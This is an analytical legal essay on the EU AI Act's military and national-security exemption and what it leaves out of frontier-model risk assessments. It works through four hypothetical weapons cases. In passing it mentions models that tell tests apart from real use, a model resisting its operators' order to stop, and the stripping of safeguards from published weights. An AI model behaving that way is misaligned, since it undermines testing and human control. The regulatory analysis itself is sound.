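# Military and national-security exemptions in AI law and what they leave untested in general-purpose models

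## How legal definitions decide what an AI model is tested for

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to find out whether those models could contribute to very large-scale harm. A similar duty starts in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois in January 2028. All of these laws, or the codes that spell them out, list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over a model. None lists guns, missiles or armed drones by name. Military use falls mostly under other rules, including older bodies of law on weapons and the conduct of war. The EU AI Act, as the European Commission summarises it, exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and California's law excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

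General-purpose models fit the division between military and civilian AI badly, because a defence ministry and a marketing department can use the same model. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic, a US developer, resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards that keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model. Whether any law requires someone to test what the model could do inside a weapon is a separate question that depends largely on legal definitions.

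### Models, systems and their makers

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned patterns from a large and varied body of data and can do many different tasks, such as summarising a report, writing computer code or generating an image. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a network of connected units arranged in layers. During training, the model processes examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are files, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Bengio and colleagues group models for robotics and navigation with chatbots, along with AI agents, which act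 on a computer with limited human oversight.

*Article 3*, in the online copy of the AI Act kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. California's law defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. None of these definitions depends on who will use the model or for what.

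Most people use a model only through an AI system, meaning a product that contains a model, such as a chat application, a translation service or a tool that sorts job applications. The AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market is the model's provider, and an organisation that uses a finished system in its work is a deployer. When a provider builds its own model into a system and sells that system, the duties for the model still apply alongside those for the system, according to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.

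### From a definition to a set of tests

A capability assessment is an attempt to find out what a model can do, particularly what harm it could do by itself or help a person do. Evaluators may ask the model expert questions, give it a practical task such as breaking into a test network, or hire people to attack its safeguards. In a human uplift study, they compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The relevant knowledge for some weapons is secret, so evaluators use substitute tasks that resemble the classified ones.

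Tests of this kind are narrow. A model can fail every question about growing a pathogen and still be very good at planning a drone's route, which the pathogen test would not show. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, even within the field a test covers. They report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

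Testing is also expensive. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. It also calls for evaluators with expertise in the risk being tested, for instance a doctorate or three years of work in the field, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Every extra item in the assessment scope (the list of risks and capabilities for which a developer tests a model) therefore takes money and time, and a developer has little commercial reason to add one that no rule requires.

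The Code shows how a legal phrase turns into laboratory work. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale. Nobody can test for that directly. The Code breaks it down as follows:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons (the usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, through a structured process of its own.
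2. For each identified risk it writes scenarios, that is, accounts of how the harm might come about.
3. It runs evaluations, and has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it in those scenarios.
4. It compares the results with tiers that it has set in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and the developer must define them by what the model can do.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, or it holds the model back.

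In a hypothetical case, a developer might write a scenario under the CBRN heading in which a person without laboratory training tries to make a toxin. The evaluation would measure how much further novices get with the model than without it, and the capability tier might be the point at which the model makes up for most of the training they lack. Without that heading, the developer would have to identify the scenario in its own search for further risks and then judge that the risk was systemic. It could also use other criteria where capability tiers are unsuitable, which the Code permits for risks outside the compulsory four.

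California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, mass casualties or very large property damage that comes about in one of a few listed ways. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, and must publish a summary of the results with each new frontier model. The state does not write the tests, but METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the framework is binding, since a developer that violates its own can be fined up to one million dollars per violation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the legislature merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk" during the bill's passage, so a single definition now determines which capabilities the framework must cover.

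The choice of definition therefore matters more than the procedure. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that they set out largely the same procedure, in which developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them, but differ on which risks count. Two developers could follow the same four steps and run different tests because only one has large-scale manipulation on its list of risks.

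The laws may, though, have copied tests that developers already used. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023, two years before California passed its law, and the policies that METR first studied, in August 2024, all used capability thresholds. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. CSIS likewise observes that the state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the more demanding ones failed. A match between a developer's tests and a statute's list therefore doesn't show whether the developer followed the statute or legislators copied the developers.

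### Attaching a duty to a use or to a capability

A legislature regulating AI has to decide what triggers the law. One option is the system's use. The Commission's standard example is a tool that screens CVs. Because its maker intends it for deciding who gets a job, the AI Act classes it as high-risk, and the maker must put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight) before selling it. Similar software that sorts a shop's customer emails would normally carry no such duty, even if the code were nearly identical. The classification depends on the "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so the provider's own documents largely determine the system's legal class.

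The other possibility is to base the duty to assess a model on what it can do. Such a capability-based obligation applies regardless of who uses the model or why. For example, if a chatbot that people use for homework, letters and recipes runs on one of the most advanced models, that model's provider must still assess whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

Regulators cannot measure every model's abilities before deciding whether the law applies, so they start with a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California's threshold is 10^26. The European Commission may lift the presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, and it may designate a smaller model that is. California has no such correction for individual models, so a model above its threshold is a frontier model whatever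 its capabilities. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, which include assessing what their frontier models can do.

A law can also exempt a system from duties because of what it is used for, and most military exemptions are purpose-based in this way. A statute can combine these exemptions with duties based on a model's capabilities, as the AI Act does. Lawyers then have to work out what happens when a model with capability-based duties goes to a user with a purpose-based exemption. People disagree about whether capability or purpose is the better basis.

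### Weapons and the law of war

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are classed separately from conventional weapons because a single one can kill very many people, and because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and restrict nuclear ones. Conventional weapons are all other weapons, such as guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones. States may lawfully own and use most of them, and they cause most deaths in war.

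International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states and fighters in war. Among other things, it requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A weapons review is a state's check, before it fields a new weapon, that using the weapon would be lawful.

Two forms of military AI matter most for the law. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes, for example by sorting surveillance images or proposing an order of priority. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person, although governments and international forums disagree about the exact definition. The distinction is less clear when a person approves every recommendation within seconds, because that person may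 add very little to the decision.

These rules cover different things and bind different parties. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and the frontier-AI laws of the three US states apply to the model and bind its developer. Export controls, where they cover model weights, bind whoever transfers the weights abroad. International humanitarian law, weapons reviews and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concern the weapon and the state that fields it, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems binds only the US defence department. Some companies have also made voluntary declarations about their models, and some governments about their armed forces. A company that sells access to a model does not field the weapon that uses it, and the state that does may know little about how the company trained or tested the model.

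### Four test cases

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The company earns more than $500 million a year, sells access to the model in the EU and the United States, and did not design it for military purposes. The first three cases below involve the same unmodified model but differ in who uses it and what part people play in the decision to attack. In the fourth, another party obtains the model's weights.

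1. A private group with no connection to any government buys ordinary commercial access. It uses the model to help build armed drones: to choose parts, write flight-control software and find faults. The explosives are conventional, and members of the group steer the drones and pick the targets themselves.
2. A defence ministry uses the model in a decision-support system. The model reads intelligence reports and surveillance data and ranks possible targets, and a human commander decides which of them to attack, if any.
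3. A defence contractor builds the model into a drone and sells the drone to the armed forces. After launch, the drone selects and attacks targets itself. The developer of the model plays no part in designing the weapon.
4. A foreign military obtains the weights. It may have stolen them, bought them under a licence, or downloaded them after the company decided to publish them. It runs the model on its own computers, where the company can neither monitor the use nor cut it off. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall published weights, and that users can more easily strip the safeguards from such a model.

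## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national-security uses

In the EU, two of the four cases, the ministry that ranks targets and the contractor that builds a drone, depend on Article 2(3) of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's online guide, reproduces the article and the relevant recitals, which are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Each of Article 2(3)'s three subparagraphs puts something different outside the Act's scope.

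The opening subparagraph excludes areas outside Union law from the Act and preserves the member states' powers over national security. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests on two such powers, over the internal market and over data protection, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The subparagraph therefore largely restates a limit that would exist anyway, but it adds that the limit applies whichever body a state entrusts with national-security work, including a private company.

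The next subparagraph contains what people usually call the military exemption. It excludes an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The provision names three ways of doing so: placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The first two terms come from product law. Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use to the organisation that will use it, or starting to use one's own system. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "use" covers any later moment in the system's life. The exclusion can therefore begin at any of these points, so a system built for hospitals can be outside the Act while an army uses it. The Commission's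 summary is narrower than the provision because it requires a system to be "exclusively designed" for these purposes.

The last subparagraph of Article 2(3) deals with systems that never reach the EU market. The Act normally covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by running its software abroad. If a firm outside the EU analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to a European defence ministry, the general rule would apply to it, but Article 2(3) exempts it provided that the ministry uses the results only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

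The exclusion in the second and third subparagraphs applies "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the activity. In the Commission's example, an intelligence agency hires a private operator to identify people in real time from camera images, and the operator's work is exempt, just as the agency's own would be. Without these words, an army could run a system free of the Act while a contractor operating it for the army had to comply. By the same principle, the Act still covers some security bodies. Police forces have to follow it when they use AI against crime, and so do Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

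### How a system comes back under the Act

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, and Recital 24 explains how it applies when a system has more than one purpose or changes hands.

| Supply and use | Position | Who must ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplies the system only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and nobody uses it for anything else | Outside the Act | Nobody |
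| The provider supplies it for one of these purposes and also for a civilian or police purpose | Inside the Act, although military and security bodies remain free to use it for their own purposes | The provider |
| The provider supplies it for a military purpose, and someone later uses it for another purpose, even temporarily | Inside the Act | Whoever uses it for the new purpose, unless it already complies |
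| The provider supplies it for a civilian or police purpose, and a military body later uses it | The military use is outside the Act | Nobody for the military use; the provider keeps its duties for the civilian supply |

The Commission calls systems offered for both excluded and non-excluded uses "dual use". If a company offers face-recognition software both to the police and to an intelligence service, it must make the software comply with the Act, but the intelligence service can then use the software without following the Act.

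In her 2024 Verfassungsblog article *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou concludes that suppliers with both security and other customers will have to develop two systems, only one of which complies with the Act. That seems too strong, because the recital allows a provider to sell one compliant system to everybody. The provider needs a second version only if it wants to spare its security customers the Act's requirements, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that such a version would be profitable.

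Under Recital 24, "an AI system" falls outside the Act once someone uses it for military purposes. Read alone, this could mean that once an army buys a product, its provider no longer has duties under the Act towards any hospital that bought the same product. The words "where and in so far" in the Article itself support the reading in the table's last row, that only the military use is excluded. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

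### Different reasons for defence and for national security

Recital 24 justifies the defence and national-security exclusions separately. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) and the particular character of the member states' and the Union's defence policies, which are subject to public international law. It calls international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force. For national security, it again cites Article 4(2), along with the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it, but does not mention international law.

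What applies in place of the Act therefore differs between defence and national security. In defence it is mostly published law, so anyone can check whether that law requires AI systems to be tested. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a commentary in French, argues that the exclusion is justified because lethal autonomous weapons need international rather than regional rules. That argument relies partly on rules that states had not yet agreed when the Act passed.

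National law governs national-security uses of AI in place of the Act, and much of it may be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions recur across the countries it covers. The study leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists.

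### How the exclusion widened during the negotiations

The Commission's original proposal exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital limited the exemption further, to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), compares the proposal with its first revision. In 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, the body that represents member-state governments, proposed a compromise that added national security to the exemption. The compromise also removed the limiting recital and added the argument about lethal force that remains in Recital 24.

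Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that by November 2022 the Council's negotiating position exempted the military, the defence sector and national security. The final Act largely followed the Council's position. It also contains the wording on the type of entity and the rule on output from abroad, neither of which was in the Commission's proposal.

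Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors, and on people present at the negotiations. It describes France as having engineered many of the changes. The changes it highlights concern police and border surveillance, particularly the use of AI in public places where officers have national-security concerns. ECNL's examples are also mostly about surveillance. These critics were not arguing about whether a general-purpose model might end up in a weapon.

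ECNL objected that nobody had defined "military purposes". By its count, the Treaty on European Union uses ten related phrases, such as "military assets" and "military capabilities", but not that one. ECNL asked what would happen if soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission used cameras that identify people and infer their emotions. Recital 24 partly answers this, because it lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act, but it is still unclear whether the Act would cover an armed peacekeeping patrol's use of such cameras. ECNL and seven other organisations proposed confining the military exemption to operations under the EU's foreign and security policy, and letting states claim a national-security exemption only where it was strictly necessary and proportionate. The legislators adopted neither proposal.

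EU legislators had another opportunity to revise the exclusion in 2026, when they amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. A marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows changes to other parts of Article 2 but none to paragraph 3, which contains the exclusion.

### What the Court of Justice does to the limits

The EU's Court of Justice limits what governments can treat as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about laws that made communications companies keep data on their customers, the Court defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Later judgments found that road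 safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside the definition, as the European Commission notes in its guidelines.

The Court also held that a state cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure serves national security. A government that described its traffic cameras as a national-security system would probably lose in court. A similar rule exists for arms. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets states depart from EU rules to protect essential security interests connected with weapons and war material, but according to a recital in a Council of the EU text on firearms, they must show that the departure is necessary.

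The position of private contractors is less clear. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national-security exception to what the state does by itself. On this reading, once a government imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply to them. Article 2(3) makes no such distinction, so in her view it arguably conflicts with the case law, and a future judgment might narrow it. She ranks the case law above the Act because she considers it part of the EU's primary law.

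One weakness in the argument is that the Court was interpreting the scope of existing privacy law, and legislators may be free to give a new law a narrower scope than the treaties allow. When Vogiatzoglou wrote, in December 2024, nobody had put the question to the Court. The case law applies more clearly to data protection, where EU law can still cover a system that the AI Act exempts, for example when a security service uses personal data that an internet provider first collected.

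The line between national security and public security causes more difficulty in everyday practice, because the Act covers AI used for public security. EU law defines public security as protection against a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, which is nearly how it defines national security. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature, seriousness and specific circumstances of the threat. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that threats to national security are severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A developer cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats the product will be used against. ECNL makes the same point with the example that a developer will not build separate systems for investigating drug gangs and bomb threats.

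ECNL also cites Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally for national security. Police forces allegedly used it too, and the result was human-rights violations in many countries. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* describes a dispute over facial recognition in Hungary, in which campaigners asked the Commission to take action for breach of the Act. Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption, but the article warns that it easily could.

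This uncertainty mostly affects surveillance. Selecting targets in an armed conflict is a military purpose on almost any definition, so an argument over the limits of public security is unlikely to bring an army's targeting software under the Act.

### Military systems that later enter civilian markets

A system that was exempt while the army used it has not been checked under the Act when a civilian user acquires it. Besliu reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that checking it then is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data, trained the model or chose its assumptions. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, adds that a system trained under military conditions may fail to meet civilian standards. For example, its training data may be classified or skewed towards one kind of operation.

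Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies on behalf of the defence sector that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Slijper doubts that these standards are enough, since military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring.

Both positions can be right because they concern different checks. A procurement standard can show that a surveillance tool works reliably in the field without showing whether its training data represent the people of a city where the police later want to use it. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include that kind of data quality.

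Although the check comes late, the law still requires a full conformity assessment before a provider can sell a former military system for a high-risk civilian use. A provider that cannot document its data should fail. The safeguard is weaker when a system is reused without a new sale. Recital 24 then makes the new user responsible for compliance, and a police force that borrows an army's system may not have access to the documents it needs.

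It is less clear how often such transfers happen. Besliu points to two military research projects financed by the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI has 18 million euros for AI that adapts to military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN has 13.5 million euros for automated handling of cyber incidents on military networks. HENSOLDT, which takes part in FaRADAI, and Indra, which leads EU-GUARDIAN, also develop products with both military and civilian uses. HENSOLDT says that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors have gone into civilian use. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends, so transfers could occur without the EU recording them.

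### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI distinguishes between defence and national security more than the EU AI Act does. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and the convention binds the states that join it. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence completely, in line with the Council's founding statute, which places them outside its remit.

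The national-security clause lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, rather than excluding national security outright. The state is still expected to respect international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou notes that the convention's explanatory report lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the obligations that still apply. She finds the exemption difficult to justify because the human-rights convention has no general exclusion for national security.

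Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains no comparable condition. It exempts military, defence and national-security systems on the same terms, although EU member states remain bound by their human-rights treaties. The difference has little practical effect for a developer, because the convention places obligations on states. If a state applies neither the convention's national-security clause nor its own law to a system, the convention does not require anyone to test that system.

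### Systems, not models

The exemption for military, defence and national-security uses in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and does not mention models. In the same article, the exclusions for scientific research and for research and testing before release both cover "AI systems or AI models", and the list of those bound by the Act names providers of general-purpose models separately. Likewise, Recital 24, on defence, concerns only systems, while Recital 25, on research, covers both.

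A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is usually taken to keep its duties for the model even if some of its customers are armies. An exemption for a customer's system does not extend to the model inside it.

The distinction between models and systems can be hard to apply because most people reach a model only through a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act treats an AI agent as a system, since it usually has an interface. When a soldier types a question into a commercial chat application, that use can be exempt while the provider's duties for the underlying model continue.

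The position is less certain for a model that a company builds for one defence ministry and sells to nobody else. The model is still not an AI system, so the literal wording does not exempt it. But a government could rely on the opening subparagraph, which is not limited to systems, and argue that regulating the model would interfere with its powers over national security. A court might also find it odd to exempt a weapon but regulate a component made only for that weapon. If the ministry trained the model itself and kept it, the duties on models might not apply, because they begin with commercial supply.

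### The ministry and the contractor

In case 2, if the ministry belongs to a member state and uses its target-ranking system only to rank targets, the system is outside the Act. It makes no difference whether a private company built or operates it, or whether a commander approves each target. If the ministry lent the system to the border police, who used it to rank vehicles for inspection, the system would fall under the Act and the police would have to make sure it complied.

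The Act also wouldn't normally cover a system used by a ministry outside the EU. If the ministry shared the system's rankings with a European ally for a joint operation, the rule on output used exclusively for military purposes would keep the system exempt.

In case 3 the contractor is the provider of the drone's AI system. The exclusion applies even though the contractor is a private company selling for profit, because it supplies the drone only for a military purpose. The Commission gives AI that operates drones as an example of what may count as high-risk in civilian products. The same contractor might need a conformity assessment for a drone that inspects power lines, while this Act would not require one for the drone that attacks people. If the contractor offered a single control system for both, that system would also have a civilian purpose, and the contractor would have to make it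 comply with the Act.

In both cases, the developer sells access to the model in the EU, so it must still assess the model for systemic risks even though the ministry and the contractor are exempt. The exclusion therefore doesn't prevent anyone from testing how well the model ranks targets or guides a drone to them. Whether the developer must run these tests depends on what counts as a systemic risk.

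## What EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to assess

The AI Act requires a provider to assess systemic risks only if its model is general-purpose, is on the EU market and is among the most capable. Even then, the provider has to consider weapons only to the extent that the harm they could do is a systemic risk.

### When a model comes under the duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for applying these conditions: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that figure is still outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as sharpening images or playing video games. By the same logic, a model trained only to find armoured vehicles in aerial photographs would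 not be general-purpose, even if it were very useful to an army.

A provider can place a model on the EU market by selling access over the internet, publishing the weights, building the model into an app, or copying it onto a customer's computers. The provider's location makes no difference. The Commission also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

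Providers must assess systemic risks if their model falls under Article 51, which covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Other providers of general-purpose models have only duties on documentation and copyright. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can contest the presumption, for example with test results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission considers safeguards a way of managing a risk that still exists.

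Training the model in the four test cases took more than 10^26 operations, which is more than ten times the threshold. Its provider would find it hard to argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model. If the provider adapts the model for a military customer, the adapted version remains part of the model the provider must assess. If the customer adapts the model instead, the customer becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and it says few adaptations currently exceed this.

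### Article 55 and the definition of systemic risk

Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

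Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) breaks the definition into three essential characteristics:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may result from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
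- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them.

The definition neither names nor excludes any weapon. If the risk from conventional weapons made with a model's help met all three conditions, Article 55 would require the provider to assess it, even if the Code did not mention it. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

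### The four compulsory risks

Every signatory of the Code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks, which only partly cover weapons and military use. The examples in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

| Compulsory risk | What the Code covers | Where it stops for weapons and military use |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or by making the effects much worse | Covers a drone that sprays a nerve agent, but not one that carries explosives |
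| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Covers a model that resists its operators' order to stop, but not a weapon that works as they intend |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Covers hacking a power grid, but not bombing it |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do | Covers a model that deceives a general, but not one that makes an ordinary mistake in advising him |

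For each compulsory risk, the provider must define at least one capability tier that its model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because evaluations may not reveal everything the model can do and users may get around the safeguards.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's public summary listed the same four risks as the Code and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Like the Code's list, the summary did not include conventional weapons.

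The Code's rules on protecting model weights matter for case 4, in which a foreign military may steal the weights. The provider must choose which attackers its security should withstand, including hostile non-state groups, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. A foreign military has far greater resources, but the provider must plan for it only if it is among the "other expected threat actors". The security requirements end once the provider publishes the weights, but the duty to assess systemic risks continues.

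### The search for further risks

To find systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, the provider first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It then analyses their nature and sources and decides which are systemic. Those go through the same steps as the compulsory risks.

The Code's Appendix 1.1 sets out five kinds of risk for the provider to put on the list. One is "Risks to public security", and the others are risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, and violent or radicalising content, but no weapons.

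Appendix 1.3 of the Code gives a non-exhaustive list of potential sources of systemic risk, which providers use when analysing risks they have already identified. One entry covers CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". The Code therefore requires providers to consider public security but only prompts them to consider weapons other than CBRN ones, and it never mentions conventional weapons by name.

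It is also unclear whether "other such" covers any weapon or only weapons that can do harm on a scale comparable to CBRN weapons. A recital in the Code says that signatories should resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, based on the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that test, a swarm of armed drones that could kill hundreds of people is more likely to be covered than a home-made pistol.

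Several other risk sources in the appendix are abilities that an armed drone or a targeting system would need, including controlling physical systems, operating autonomously, planning over long horizons and processing several kinds of data, such as text and images. Under the appendix, providers should also consider the balance between attack and defence, and how many malicious actors might misuse the model. A provider that worked through these entries carefully would probably identify a risk from conventional weapons. If it then decided that the risk was not systemic, the Code would not require it to run any tests for that risk.

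The provider has to describe this search, and its assumptions about how customers will use the model, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office could therefore discover that a provider had never considered armed drones. The public might not find out, because the Code requires the provider to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

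The AI Office can get conventional weapons considered without amending the Code. When providers compile their lists, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If it published a notice on AI-assisted drone attacks, every signatory would have to take it into account, although each would still judge for itself whether the risk was systemic.

### Models that armies also buy

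The Act can be read as requiring a full assessment of any model on general sale, even if armies are among the buyers, and the text strongly supports this reading. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only systems, and Article 55 extends to risks from the model's use. The Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", with no exception for governments. The European Commission's guidelines also make no exception for military customers when they explain who is a provider and when a model is on the market.

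The assessment must also cover versions with few or no safeguards. If a provider removed some of a model's refusals for a defence customer, that version would count as part of the model, at least where it added to the systemic risk.

But a full assessment only has to cover systemic risks, which takes much less testing than covering everything an army might do with the model. If the model's ability to find tanks in satellite images creates no systemic risk, the provider can leave it untested and still comply.

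### Whether military harm is a systemic risk to the Union market

On the competing reading, military harm falls outside the definition of systemic risk. Systemic risk requires a significant impact on the Union market, and Article 55 concerns risks at Union level. An air strike on another continent may kill many people without noticeably affecting that market. The Act's recitals also leave lethal force to international law, so it would be odd for a product regulation to make a software company assess the conduct of a war.

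As a general rule, though, this goes too far. The impact on the market can come from harm to public security or to society as a whole, and the compulsory CBRN risk shows that this harm can include an attack with a weapon. If criminals used armed drones to close the EU's main airports, the effects on public security and trade would be large. It is difficult to see why the law should count the same attack when it involves a toxin but not when it involves explosives.

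The objection is much stronger for lawful military operations outside the EU than for attacks by private groups inside it. An attack on the EU by a foreign army falls between the two, because the harm would occur in the Union but protecting a country from invasion is a matter for its defence policy. The guidelines do not address this case, and a provider could defend either view until the Court of Justice rules on it.

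For many conventional weapons, a greater obstacle is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. If an older model or an online manual explains how to attach a grenade to a hobby drone just as well as a new model does, the new model adds little danger, and the risk is not specific to its high-impact capabilities. The result may differ if only the leading models can write software that lets fifty drones coordinate an attack while their radio links are jammed. To find out, someone would have to compare new and old models on that task.

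The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter strongly emphasize this condition. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they ask the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This confirmation would make it easier for providers to leave basic weapons advice out of their assessments, but they would still have to examine abilities that only the newest models have.

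### A model for a single defence ministry

The European Commission's examples suggest that a company can place a model on the market even if it sells the model to one defence ministry and nobody else. Copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure can count as placing it on the market, and the Commission's guidelines set no minimum number of customers. A company that delivers the weights to a ministry in the EU for payment is supplying the model commercially. If the company was already selling the model to others and only adapted it for the ministry, the duties applied before the ministry became a customer.

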